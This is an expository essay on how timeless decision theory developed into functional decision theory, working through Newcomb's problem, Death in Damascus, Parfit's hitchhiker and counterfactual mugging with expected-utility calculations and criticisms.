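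Yudkowsky's second complaint, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, is that the causal calculation gives poor predictions. If a causal agent thinks box B has a 50% chance of being full, she calculates an expected value of $501,000 for taking both boxes. But if the predictor is 99% accurate, someone who has just taken both boxes should expect $11,000. The causal agent can make this second forecast too, as soon as she has chosen. She used the $501,000 only to compare with the $500,000 she calculated for taking one box, and the $1,000 difference correctly measures what the extra box adds. So Yudkowsky shows that the numbers in her calculation are not forecasts, but a causal theorist never needed them to be.

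### The rule

TDT keeps the do operation and moves it from the physical act to the logical node. The one-sentence version in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* begins "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement", and it goes on to include every other instance and simulation of that computation. Written out in full, the formula from the same post is:

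argmax over A of Σ U(O) · P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe), summed over all outcomes O

- A is one of the outputs the agent is considering, O is a possible outcome, and U(O) is its utility. "Argmax" means that she returns the A with the largest sum.
- The symbol □→ means "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …". To evaluate it, she sets the logical node to A and recomputes whatever lies downstream.
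- "This computation" means the very calculation that the formula describes. Yudkowsky would write the self-reference with a Gödelian diagonal, a technique from the logician Kurt Gödel that lets a formula contain a description of itself.
- "Rest of universe" covers her other knowledge about the world, including the state in which the computation began.

If we write D for the logical node, the expected utility of an output a is:

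EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(D = a)) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o

CDT has do(a) where this formula has do(D = a), and the two are otherwise the same.

The agent needs to know what to hold fixed while she does this. She first conditions on the initial state of her computation, which includes her preferences. This screens off the outside influences that made her the agent she is. Yudkowsky's examples are education and upbringing, which help determine *which* person makes a decision but leave the decision up to that person. Next, she cuts the logical node off from its parents and draws no further conclusions about them. Finally, she recomputes everything downstream of the node, including her own act, the acts of any copies and all their effects. She recomputes even downstream facts she already knows, which will matter when an agent has observed something that depends on her choice.

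An example of Drescher's, which Yudkowsky discusses in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, shows why a TDT agent must not reason upstream. An agent can perform any of several numbered acts, each worth its own number. She correctly values act 7 at 7, then considers act 6 and reasons, "I always choose the best act. I know of one worth 7. So if I choose act 6, it must be worth at least 7." Each step follows, given that she really does always choose the best act, but act 6 is worth 6. Her mistake is to treat her hypothetical choice as evidence about the calculation that would lead to it. TDT's surgery on the logical node removes that inference.

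Yudkowsky thinks the counterfactual surgery may also be needed to stop a regress, and he suggests that this is why decisions involve it at all. An agent who had to predict her own output in order to choose it would have to run her decision procedure inside itself, and that inner run would need another inside it. The surgery avoids this by setting the output directly, so she can evaluate a decision without computing what she would decide.

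In a reply to the same post, Drescher restated TDT without asking the agent to identify with anything abstract. The agent can think of herself as one of several physical agents that carry out roughly the same computation. She then asks what would be true if she performed a given act, counting the consequences of that output wherever the computation runs. Drescher thought this wording gave the same theory and had two advantages: it made TDT easier to compare with other theories that start from physical acts, and it suited people, who don't have TDT built in and would need to be persuaded to adopt it.

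### Newcomb's problem and the twins

In Newcomb's problem, the logical node leads to the million dollars along one path and to the agent's act along another:

output → simulated choice → contents of box B → payoff

output → agent's act → payoff

Suppose that the predictor uses a perfect simulation. The agent sets the output to each value in turn and follows both paths.

- "One box": the simulation takes one box, so the predictor fills box B. The agent takes it and gets $1,000,000.
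- "Two boxes": the simulation takes both boxes, so the predictor leaves box B empty. The agent takes both and gets $1,000.

The timeless agent takes one box. If the predictor is 99% accurate and we treat its errors as noise on the path to the box, the same calculation gives $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. The evidential agent gets the same figures, but she gets them by treating her act as evidence.

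The dominance argument for two-boxing compared the acts at a fixed probability p that box B is full. With a perfect simulation, p is 1 when the TDT agent supposes the output "one box" and 0 when she supposes "two boxes", so neither output leads to the $1,001,000 for taking both boxes when B is full. A two-boxer will answer that p should stay the same, since nothing the agent does now can physically affect the box. A defender of TDT agrees that the choice has no physical effect on the box, but denies that only physical effects should count.

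The prisoner's dilemma against a twin has the same structure, with the twin in place of the predictor. In the long abstract of the 2010 report, Yudkowsky promises to treat the dilemma, but he doesn't work through it in the sections on timeless diagrams and the decision procedure. One logical node leads to both twins' acts, so each twin gets $1,000,000 if the output is "cooperate" and $1,000 if it is "defect", and a TDT agent therefore cooperates.

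But she doesn't cooperate with everyone. If the other player is a machine that always makes the same move, no arrow runs from her logical node to that move, and she gains by defecting. She can therefore handle the mixed group that superrationality didn't cover. Suppose she had received Hofstadter's letter and believed that k of the other nineteen players ran her computation. Of the rest, c would cooperate and the others would defect, whatever she decided.

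- Output C: she gets $3 from each of the k and each of the c, or 3k + 3c.
- Output D: she gets $5 from each of the c and $1 from everyone else, or 19 + 4c.

She should cooperate when 3k is greater than 19 + c. If nobody cooperates independently, at least seven of the nineteen others must share her computation. If six people cooperate independently, as in the real group, at least nine must share it, because each independent cooperator raises her payoff from defecting more than her payoff from cooperating.

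In the discussion under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky considers the same effect and remarks that a small group of agents who decide alike might get away with defection where a large group would not. But he adds that if every small group reasons this way, they are all reasoning alike and together form a large group. The sum above avoids this complication by taking k as given, and TDT has no general method for finding k.

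### The chewing-gum problem

Yudkowsky's diagram of the gum problem has no arrow between the gene and the agent's logical node, even though her genes have some influence on what she decides. The gene affects which computation a person runs, but it can't alter the output of any computation. Similarly, a factory worker can set a calculator to 678 × 987 or to 678 × 988, which determines the product that appears on the screen, but the worker can't change what either product is.

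gene → which computation the person runs → chewing → abscess

outputs of the possible computations → chewing

gene → abscess

To see what follows, suppose there are two computations, X and Y. For illustration, 95% of the people who run X carry the gene, and 5% of those who run Y do. An agent who knows that she runs X already has bad news about her genes. She sets the output of X to each value in turn, and since no path leads from that output to the gene, her probability of being a carrier stays at 95% both times. With the death rates given earlier:

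- Chew: 0.95 × 89% + 0.05 × 8% ≈ 85% risk of death
- Abstain: 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 11% ≈ 95% risk of death

She chews. An agent who runs Y also chews, because her risk is about 12% if she chews and 15% if she abstains. The evidential agent in the earlier example compared 85% with 15%, but no agent faces that choice, whichever computation she runs, because the first figure is the risk for a likely carrier who chews and the second is the risk for a likely non-carrier who abstains.

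This gives TDT a reply to Nozick, who asked one-boxers what distinguishes Newcomb's problem from cases like this one. Suppose an observer knows exactly which computation the agent runs, and then learns its output from a copy in another room. In the gum problem, the output tells her nothing more about the gene, because the gene was related to the output only through which computation the agent runs, and she already knew that. In Newcomb's problem, she learns whether box B is full. This difference doesn't depend on any view about what the agent should do, and it remains after the predictor has left.

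The reply depends on the agent knowing which computation she runs. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky compares this to Eells's tickle defence, which also requires agents to observe their own desires. He concedes that his formulation of the theory doesn't cover an agent who can't observe her own utility function. Most people are at least partly in that position. They might still conclude that they should chew, because neither X's output nor Y's affects the gene, but the formula no longer identifies a single node as theirs.

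The statistics in the story also can't come from a population of TDT agents. X and Y would both output "chew", so everyone would chew, and chewing would no longer be evidence of the gene. The people in the study must have decided in some other way, which gives a TDT agent another reason not to estimate her own risk of dying from their death rates.

### The missing algorithm

In about two pages of his 2010 report, Yudkowsky describes the timeless decision procedure in words and applies it to Newcomb's problem. The procedure evaluates the expected utility of each possible output of the computation that is now running, and returns the output with the highest expected utility. Yudkowsky postpones the formal algorithm, which never appears in the report, because he wants to add steps related to *ratifiability*, a condition that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey had proposed for evidential decision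 theory. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best to the agent when she supposes that she has made a final decision to do it.

The 2009 formula defines the quantity that an agent should maximise, but someone still has to give her the graph and identify her node in it. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky also names two open problems that arise when agents reason about each other. One is which agent's move comes first in the *logical* order. The other is how to choose a conditional strategy, such as "cooperate if she does", in response to another agent's conditional strategy.

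The report's last section, *Change and Determination*, is about what it means to choose when the outcome is already fixed. Yudkowsky distinguishes changing something, which means making it different from how it was before, from determining it. Nobody changes the future in that sense, because it happens only once, but our decisions do determine what it will be. A TDT agent can say the same about box B. Her choice at 8 a.m. doesn't turn an empty box into a full one, but the output of her computation determines whether the box has been empty or full since the predictor acted.

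That removes the suggestion of backward causation, much as Hofstadter's example of the corrected sum did for the sealed envelopes. A two-boxer could accept the distinction and still object that "determine" now covers two relations. Someone's decision to turn on a lamp causes the light, whereas her decision to take one box shares a logical ancestor with the million dollars. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether she should care about the second relation as much as the first, and using "determine" for both doesn't settle the disagreement.

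## How did timeless decision theory become functional decision theory, and what changed?

TDT's central instruction survived in FDT almost unchanged. The agent still supposes that her decision procedure gives a particular output, works out what would follow, and picks the output with the best results. But between 2009 and 2020, several people gave the theory new terms, a set of equations and a different way of handling what the agent has observed.

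### From forum posts to a philosophy journal

Yudkowsky posted *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* on LessWrong on 20 July 2009, before readers knew what TDT was, and they tried to guess the theory from his remarks. On 13 August another contributor, Wei Dai, posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish soon, so he combined ideas from the forum with a few of his own. His agent is an algorithm that knows its own source code, receives its memories and sensory data as a string, and must choose an output. His proposal became updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent picks the best rule for mapping observations to acts without first updating on what she has observed.

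Dai also asked Yudkowsky why he hadn't mentioned earlier that TDT was mainly about logical uncertainty. Yudkowsky replied with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, and the long report followed in 2010.

Soares and Fallenstein brought the two lines of work together in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a 2014 technical report reissued in 2015. They attribute two ideas to UDT. The agent chooses a *policy*, a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation, instead of a single act, and it imagines changing the logical output of its algorithm, not the physical output of its hardware. They credit the second idea to Yudkowsky and, independently, to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. They also sketch a graphical version of UDT that is very close to FDT. The agent's algorithm has its own node, and the agent sets that node to each policy in turn, works out the consequences, and returns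 the policy with the highest expected utility.

The name "functional decision theory" (FDT) first appeared in print in 2017. According to *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky and Soares first drafted a much longer paper, then shortened it after feedback from philosophers. Some of the material they cut became a second paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein presented in Seattle that May. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) calls FDT a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky and Soares released the shortened original, *Functional Decision Theory*, later in 2017 and revised it in 2018. Levinstein and Soares (2020) published the final version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* in the *Journal of Philosophy*, eleven years after the first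 posts.

MIRI explains that the theory is "functional" because it treats an agent as carrying out a function that maps her goals and observations to her acts. If she sometimes chooses at random, one of her observations can be a random number. Yudkowsky's 2010 report used a node for a computation with every input fixed. A function yields a separate computation for each input, so FDT can have a separate node for each thing the agent might observe.

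### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky had based his argument for logical nodes on an observer's uncertainty about two calculators, but Yudkowsky and Soares start from dependence. They say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both *subjunctively depends* on that function. Two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048 will both show 7336, even if their designs differ. Errors weaken the dependence but don't remove it, so if a predictor has an imperfect model of the agent, its forecasts still depend on the agent's decision function.

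Yudkowsky and Soares use two examples to distinguish subjunctive dependence from other relations. In the first, a scribe in Paris watches a calculator and writes down what it shows. What she writes depends on the display causally, and also subjunctively, because she would have written something different if the display had been different. They conclude that causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence.

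In the second example, the Paris calculator is pink and, by coincidence, so is a calculator in Tokyo. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. The match between the colours is only statistical, so a functional agent ignores it when she works out what would follow if one of them changed.

The scribe fits the definition only loosely. The definition relates physical systems to a function, but she needn't do any arithmetic herself, and what she writes depends on a physical display. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have a broader relation in mind, in which B depends on A if B would have been different had A been different. Causal dependence is a special case of that relation. The scribe could have bought a green calculator, so supposing that she did is ordinary. But FDT needs suppositions about the agent's own decision function that are impossible, like the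 supposition that 6288 + 1048 had a different sum.

Any two calculators on Earth share a good deal of history, so a common cause might explain why they agree. To rule this out, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators on opposite sides of the universe, one built by humans and one by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. The two would still agree, even though no factory or teacher connects them. Like Yudkowsky in 2010, Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether functions exist as abstract objects.

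FDT is defined by analogy with CDT, using subjunctive dependence where CDT uses causal dependence. A CDT agent imagines changing her act and whatever it causes, while an FDT agent imagines changing the output of her decision function and whatever subjunctively depends on that output. Each holds everything else fixed.

Yudkowsky and Soares also explain the contrast using the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. The word "box" is one type, and each printed occurrence of it is a token. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision to take one box and the same decision in the predictor's model of her are two tokens of one type. The causal agent intervenes on the token "my action is *a*", which leaves the predictor's token unchanged. The functional agent intervenes on the type, which changes both tokens. Soares and Levinstein summarize this as "Intervene on the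 algorithm, not on the action." They add that the theory still recommends an act, not the acquisition of a different algorithm.

### One formula, three theories

TDT had a formula for the quantity to maximise, but Yudkowsky never published the full algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares write EDT, CDT and FDT as three versions of a single formula, which they adapt from Gibbard and Harper:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ oⱼ ; x) · U(oⱼ), summed over all outcomes oⱼ

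- a is one of the acts open to the agent, and x is everything she has observed so far.
- oⱼ is a possible outcome, and U(oⱼ) is its utility.
- P(a ↪ oⱼ ; x) is the probability that oⱼ comes about in the hypothetical scenario where she performs a after observing x.

The hooked arrow is a placeholder, and each theory interprets it differently. In 1999 the philosopher James Joyce proved that an agent whose preferences and judgements of likelihood satisfy certain axioms maximises a quantity of this form, but his theorem leaves the interpretation of the arrow open. Yudkowsky and Soares use the theorem to show that FDT is as legitimate an expected utility theory as the other two. For the same reason, the theorem gives no grounds for preferring any of the three.

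The arrow can be read in two ways. Suppose an agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we learn that she picked up the $1, we will suspect that she had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had taken the $1 *instead of* the $100, she would simply be poorer. In EDT, the arrow represents what we should believe on learning of her act, as in the first case. CDT and FDT both use the second reading, which concerns what would have happened if she had acted differently, but they differ on what else would have changed.

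The three theories then become:

EDT(P, x) = argmax over a of E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a))

- P is the agent's probability distribution over the variables in her model of the world.
- V is the utility of the outcome, and E(V | …) is its average under P, given what follows the bar.
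- OBS is the variable for what she observes, and ACT is the variable for her physical act.
- G is a graph. For CDT, it shows which variables cause which. For FDT, it also shows which variables depend on the outputs of functions.
- FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) is a variable for what the FDT function returns when its inputs are P, G and x. It is the logical node.

The FDT equation differs from the CDT equation in two ways. First, the agent applies the do operation to the logical node instead of to ACT, as TDT already did. Second, she does not condition on her observation, which is new in FDT. The CDT equation includes the condition OBS = x, so an agent who observes y instead of x updates her beliefs on y. In the FDT equation, x appears only in the name of the node, so an agent who observes y keeps the same distribution and sets a different node, FDT(P̲, G̲, y̲). This affects her choice when her observation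 depends on someone's prediction of what she will do.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy, as in UDT, and then looks up the act that policy assigns to her observation. They use single acts to keep the explanation simple, and they think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

All three equations give the same answer if, setting aside the logical node itself, everything that correlates with the act does so because the act causes it. This condition usually holds in everyday life, so people rarely have to choose between the equations.

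### A model that contains its own output

The FDT equation looks circular because the agent's model has to include a variable for the output of a function that takes the model itself as one of its inputs.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she can have a variable without knowing its value. For example, her model might contain a variable named "6288 + 1048", with most of its probability on 7336. The underlines in the equation indicate that FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) is also the *name* of a variable, with the contents of P, G and x copied into the name. (If x is 3, then Zx̲ is the name Z3.) Without the underlines, FDT(P, G, x) is the act that the calculation returns. The agent manipulates the named variable to find that act.

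A full description of the model can be finite even though it has to include the name, which itself includes a full description of the model. This follows from a result that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. The technique, known as *quining*, also allows a program to print its own source code. The program stores a template of itself with one gap, along with an instruction to fill the gap with a quoted copy of the template. The completed text describes the whole program without an endless series of copies inside copies. In TDT, Yudkowsky had proposed a Gödelian diagonal for the same purpose.

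Deciding what to do with the variable is harder. Yudkowsky and Soares want an operator, "true", that takes any logical sentence and returns the probabilities that would hold if that sentence were true. Nobody has defined one, so they reuse Pearl's do operation instead and require someone to supply the graph.

### Fiona and Newcomb's problem

To compare the theories, Yudkowsky and Soares introduce three agents who follow the equations exactly. Eve follows EDT, Carl follows CDT and Fiona follows FDT. In Newcomb's problem, Fiona observes nothing that bears on her choice, so x drops out and her graph is:

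FDT(P̲, G̲) → Fiona's act → payoff

FDT(P̲, G̲) → prediction → box B → payoff

Another variable makes the prediction match the function's output 99% of the time. Fiona sets the logical node to each value in turn and recomputes everything downstream.

- "One box": she takes box B, which is full with probability 0.99, so her expected payoff is $990,000.
- "Two boxes": she takes both, and box B is full with probability 0.01, so her expected payoff is $11,000.

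The function returns "one box". These figures are the same as TDT's. Eve's should be too, but the paper prints $999,000 for her one-boxing option. This is a slip, since the paper also gives her a 0.99 probability that the box is full, but it doesn't change her choice.

If Eve is already certain that she will take both boxes, she can't calculate probabilities conditional on taking only one, because that would require dividing by zero. Her equation leaves out acts with probability zero, so she takes both. Fiona avoids this problem because she sets her node by intervention, and her calculation never uses her prior probability for either output.

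A common objection is that Fiona can follow this argument before she acts. She will then be nearly sure that she will take one box, and about 99% sure that box B is full, so it seems she should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that to consider taking both, she has to imagine the FDT function returning "two boxes" on her inputs, and in that scenario box B is probably empty. Her belief that the box is full depends on the function returning "one box", so she can't carry it over into a scenario where the function returns something else. This shows that Fiona's reasoning is stable, but it won't persuade a two-boxer, who denies that she should imagine the function's output changing.

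### An agent who doesn't know what she wants

The FDT paper also fills a gap in TDT. In 2009 Yudkowsky conceded that his formulation didn't cover an agent who can't observe her own utility function. The chewing-gum problem and the similar, better-known smoking lesion problem seem to need such an agent, because an agent who knows her own desires can use Eells's tickle defence.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of a fatal cancer, compared with 1% for people without it. Survival is worth $1,000,000. Smoking is worth $1,000 to people with the lesion, and people without it slightly dislike smoking. Smoking-lovers and everyone else therefore have different utility functions and different decision functions. The graph has a logical node for each of the two decision functions, and the lesion determines which one controls the act. No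 arrow leads from either node to the lesion.

Suppose Fiona has the lesion but doesn't know it. Let p be her probability that she has it, and q her probability that the other decision function would return "smoke". She sets the node for the function she is actually running.

- "Smoke": p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)
- "Refrain": p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

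The $10,000 and $990,000 are her expected values for survival with and without the lesion. The expected value of smoking is higher by p × $1,000, the probability that this function controls her act multiplied by the value of smoking, so she smokes.

The equation depends on which function Fiona runs, so it can pick out her node even if she doesn't know which function that is. It is still odd that she can add up utilities but can't tell whose they are. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the problem is contrived and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

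### Death in Damascus

Carl at least reaches a settled decision in Newcomb's problem, but he can't in a second puzzle, which Gibbard and Harper made well known in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there the next day, because Death's appointment book had listed Aleppo all along.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death perfectly predicts where each person will be and has already written it down. Survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing costs $1,000, and the agent knows all of this.

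| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Carl can't affect what is in the appointment book, so he gives Death a fixed probability q of going to Damascus and compares:

- Stay: $1,000,000 × (1 − q)
- Flee: $1,000,000 × q − $1,000

But he also knows that Death's destination matches his own, so q must equal his probability that he will stay. Whichever option he decides on, the other then looks better. If he is sure he will stay, q = 1 and fleeing looks better by $999,000. If he is sure he will flee, q = 0 and staying looks better by $1,001,000.

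As a way out, Joyce proposed that Carl adjust his confidence in what he will do until neither act looks better. This happens when he is 50.05% confident that he will stay, which gives each act a calculated value of $499,500. (Yudkowsky and Soares give $500,500, apparently because they added the average cost of the journey instead of subtracting it.) If Carl decides by a mental coin flip with these odds, Death can predict the flip too, so Carl dies every time, and nearly half the time he has also paid $1,000 to flee.

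Fiona's graph has arrows from her logical node to both her act and Death's prediction.

- "Stay": Death is in Damascus, and she gets $0.
- "Flee": Death is in Aleppo, and she gets −$1,000.

She stays. When she becomes confident that she will stay, neither figure changes, so she has no reason to reconsider.

The case against Carl depends partly on what he does once he is indifferent. Soares and Levinstein note that Joyce then lets the agent perform either act, while the philosopher Frank Arntzenius thinks CDT determines only what the agent should believe. Soares and Levinstein therefore have to assume that the agent follows a coin with matching odds. A causal agent who stayed in Damascus would do as well as Fiona.

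A variant from the philosopher Arif Ahmed avoids this reply. With the payoffs above, suppose someone offers Carl a truly random coin for $1. Death can't predict how it will land, so if Carl lets it decide where he goes, he has a 50% chance of survival, and the purchase is worth $499,499. Without it, he is certain to die. But by his own calculation, the better of staying and fleeing is worth at least $499,500 whatever q is, so he won't pay $1 for the coin. Fiona buys it because she expects $0 without it.

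Soares and Levinstein concede that some other version of CDT might buy the coin, so they construct a case against every standard version. In it, survival is worth $1,000, travel to Aleppo is free, and the agent has a third option of paying $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies there, she has a conversation with the gods worth $1,501 to her.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
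|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

In every column, climbing is worse than either of the other options, so Carl won't do it. He goes to Aleppo or stays in Damascus, and gets 0. Fiona knows that Death will be wherever she goes, so she compares 0, 0 and 500, and climbs. This repeats the dispute over dominance in Newcomb's problem, and a convinced two-boxer can give the same answer to both. The random coin is more awkward for Carl, because he declines a 50% chance of survival while fully expecting to die without it.

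None of these three cases favours FDT over EDT. An evidential agent also stays in Damascus, buys the coin and climbs the mountain, because she treats her choice as evidence of where Death will be.

### The two theories side by side

The main argument for the theory also changed. In 2010 Yudkowsky gave several reasons for imagining alternatives in the timeless way. One was that a curious timeless agent can try a different act once and check the result against her prediction, whereas Carl would have to revise his predictions before he tried taking one box. Another was that the worlds a causal agent imagines are visibly inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Soares rely much less on this second reason. They grant that Carl's and Fiona's hypotheticals both contain impossibilities and say the difference is practical, since Fiona ends up richer. Their main argument for FDT is that its followers do better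 across a range of problems.

FDT also makes explicit that the theory needs a graph it doesn't say how to construct. In TDT, people drew the graph using their own judgement. In FDT, the graph G is one of the function's inputs, so the quality of the equation's answer depends on the graph someone supplies. Pearl has a method for inferring causal structure from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no such method for subjunctive dependence in general. They call finding one perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

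| | TDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | A logical node stands for the agent's decision | The same |
| Kept | She sets the node and recomputes what lies downstream | The same |
| Renamed | Output of an abstract computation | Output of a decision function on a given input |
| Renamed | Dependence on a shared logical node | Subjunctive dependence |
| Changed | An observation changes her beliefs | An observation changes which node she sets |
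| Left as an input | A graph drawn by human judgement | The graph G, with no general method for finding it |

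## How should such an agent use what it has already observed?

In Newcomb's problem, the agent can't see whether box B is full when she chooses. In the next three problems, she learns something important before she acts, and TDT, UDT and FDT differ on how she should use it. A TDT agent updates her beliefs on what she knows and then sets her logical node. A UDT agent follows the policy that looked best before she observed anything. An FDT agent also keeps her earlier probabilities and uses the observation only to identify which node she is setting.

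### Parfit's hitchhiker

The first problem comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers her a ride to the city in exchange for $1,000, which she must withdraw from a cash machine when they arrive. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. Should she pay once she has reached the city?

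A causal agent keeps the money, because paying can't bring about a rescue that has already happened. An evidential agent keeps it too. She already knows she is safe, so learning that she had paid would only tell her she was $1,000 poorer. In the desert, both could foresee that they wouldn't pay, so neither could honestly promise to, and the driver would almost certainly have left them there.

In July 2009, Yudkowsky listed the hitchhiker among the problems that TDT could handle, and he repeated the claim a month later in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. He didn't work through the problem in either post, but the solution follows from TDT's procedure. The agent's logical node affects the driver's judgement of her, which affects whether she reaches the city. Her arrival is therefore downstream of the node, and a TDT agent recomputes everything downstream, even facts she already knows.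 When she supposes that her computation outputs "refuse", she also supposes that the driver detected this and drove off.

An FDT agent sets the node for what she does on reaching the city, without first assuming that she has reached it. If the driver is equally accurate about payers and refusers, she compares:

- Pay: 0.99 × −$1,000 + 0.01 × −$1,000,000 = −$10,990
- Refuse: 0.99 × −$1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

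A UDT agent compares the same two figures as the values of two policies. All three pay.

TDT's 2009 formula conditions on the "rest of universe". If an agent included her safe arrival in that and held it fixed, she would keep the money. Yudkowsky's claim to have solved the problem therefore makes sense only if the surgery overrides her observation that she has arrived.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

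Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it predicts that the agent will leave box A behind when she sees both boxes full. The agent now sees that both boxes are full.

The causal and evidential agents compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both boxes. A predictor who foresees this leaves box B empty, so they will rarely face this choice.

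Fiona, who follows FDT, has one node for what she does if she sees that box B is full and another for what she does if she sees that it is empty. She sees a full box, so she sets the first node. Let q be her probability that the second node outputs "take both".

- Take box B only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q
- Take both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

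She takes only box B, whatever q is. Oddly, she gives weight to scenarios in which the box is empty even while she sees that it is full. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the predictor modelled the reasoning she is now going through. If that reasoning had ended in "take both", she would probably have seen an empty box, and her other node would have controlled what she did.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that this problem has the same structure as the hitchhiker problem. In both cases, someone provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 if and only if they predict that the agent will then give up $1,000. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that these answers differ because the spare $1,000 stands out in one story and death in the desert stands out in the other, where refusing to pay also betrays a rescuer. They put little trust in intuitions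 that change with the framing, which seems right but also weakens their own case. If people want to pay the driver because they owe her their life, their willingness to pay is poor evidence for leaving the $1,000 in box A.

TDT's surgery also favours taking only box B here, since the contents of the box are downstream of the agent's node. But Yudkowsky gives no verdict on transparent boxes in his July 2009 post. He mentions them only in a correction, and describes a different rule for filling box B. In that version, the predictor fills it only if it forecasts that the agent will take one box *whether she sees box B full or empty*, and it has a 1% error rate. The agent then has four policies to compare:

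| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | Take box B only | $990,000 |
| Take box B only | Take both | $10,990 |
| Take both | Take box B only | $10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |

One time in a hundred, an agent following the best policy sees that box B is empty, takes only that box anyway, and leaves $1,000 behind.

An agent who sets one node at a time can miss this policy. If she is certain that she would take both boxes on seeing box B empty, taking both on seeing it full looks better by $10. If she is certain that she would take both on seeing it full, taking both on seeing it empty looks better by $990. Each belief supports the other, and she settles for $11,000. She gets stuck this way only if she is almost certain, since a doubt of two in a thousand is enough to prevent it. An agent who compares whole policies can't get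 stuck, which is a reason to prefer the policy version of FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov described the third problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and extremely reliable predictor, has tossed a fair coin. If the coin landed tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin landed heads, Omega gives her $10,000 only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. Omega tells her that the coin landed tails and asks for the $100. She had never heard of the game before the toss, and she will never meet Omega again.

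Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. After the toss, paying looks like a pure loss. If she had known about the game in advance, she could have bound herself to pay, for example by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused, but Nesov has her learn of it too late.

The causal and evidential agents refuse to pay because each takes as given that the coin landed tails. A TDT agent also refuses, even though her logical node affects Omega's prediction. The $10,000 also requires heads, and the coin is not downstream of her node. The surgery therefore leaves the coin at tails whatever output she supposes, whereas in the hitchhiker problem supposing a different output changed what she had observed. She is left comparing −$100 for paying with $0 for refusing.

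In his July 2009 post, Yudkowsky discusses the same problem with stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000. He calls "yes" the only *reflectively consistent* answer, meaning that an agent who expected many such offers would rewrite herself to accept them. But he had no general theory that gave this answer, because the agent already knows how the coin landed when Omega asks. He wanted a formal way for her to decide as if she didn't know. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he writes that Nesov and Dai may have solved one of his open problems with their updateless theory.

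Later summaries don't settle whether TDT recommends paying. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, TDT's answer "seems undefined", although Yudkowsky argued for paying if the offer recurs. That argument doesn't apply to Nesov's problem, where the offer comes only once, and a causal agent could make the same argument. TDT's formula probably implies refusing, and Yudkowsky probably thought the formula was wrong.

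FDT gives the answer he wanted, which is to pay. Fiona sets the node for what she does on seeing tails, but she doesn't condition on having seen tails, so the probability of heads stays at one half. Paying therefore has an expected value of $4,950, compared with $0 for refusing.

### Dai's theory without updating

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai calls the agent's algorithm S and the string of its memories and sensory data X. If S returned Y instead of Z on input X, every program that calls S with that input would receive Y. The choice would also affect programs that contain a different subroutine logically equivalent to S. Dai treats the physical universe as one more program that runs S.

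The agent doesn't know which program describes its universe, so its designer gives it a list of programs it cares about and a utility function over the ways they could run. When it receives X, it considers each possible output Y in turn. It looks inside the programs and estimates how they would all run if S returned Y, and then it returns the output with the highest expected utility:

Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) · U(E₁, E₂, …), summed over all combinations of execution histories

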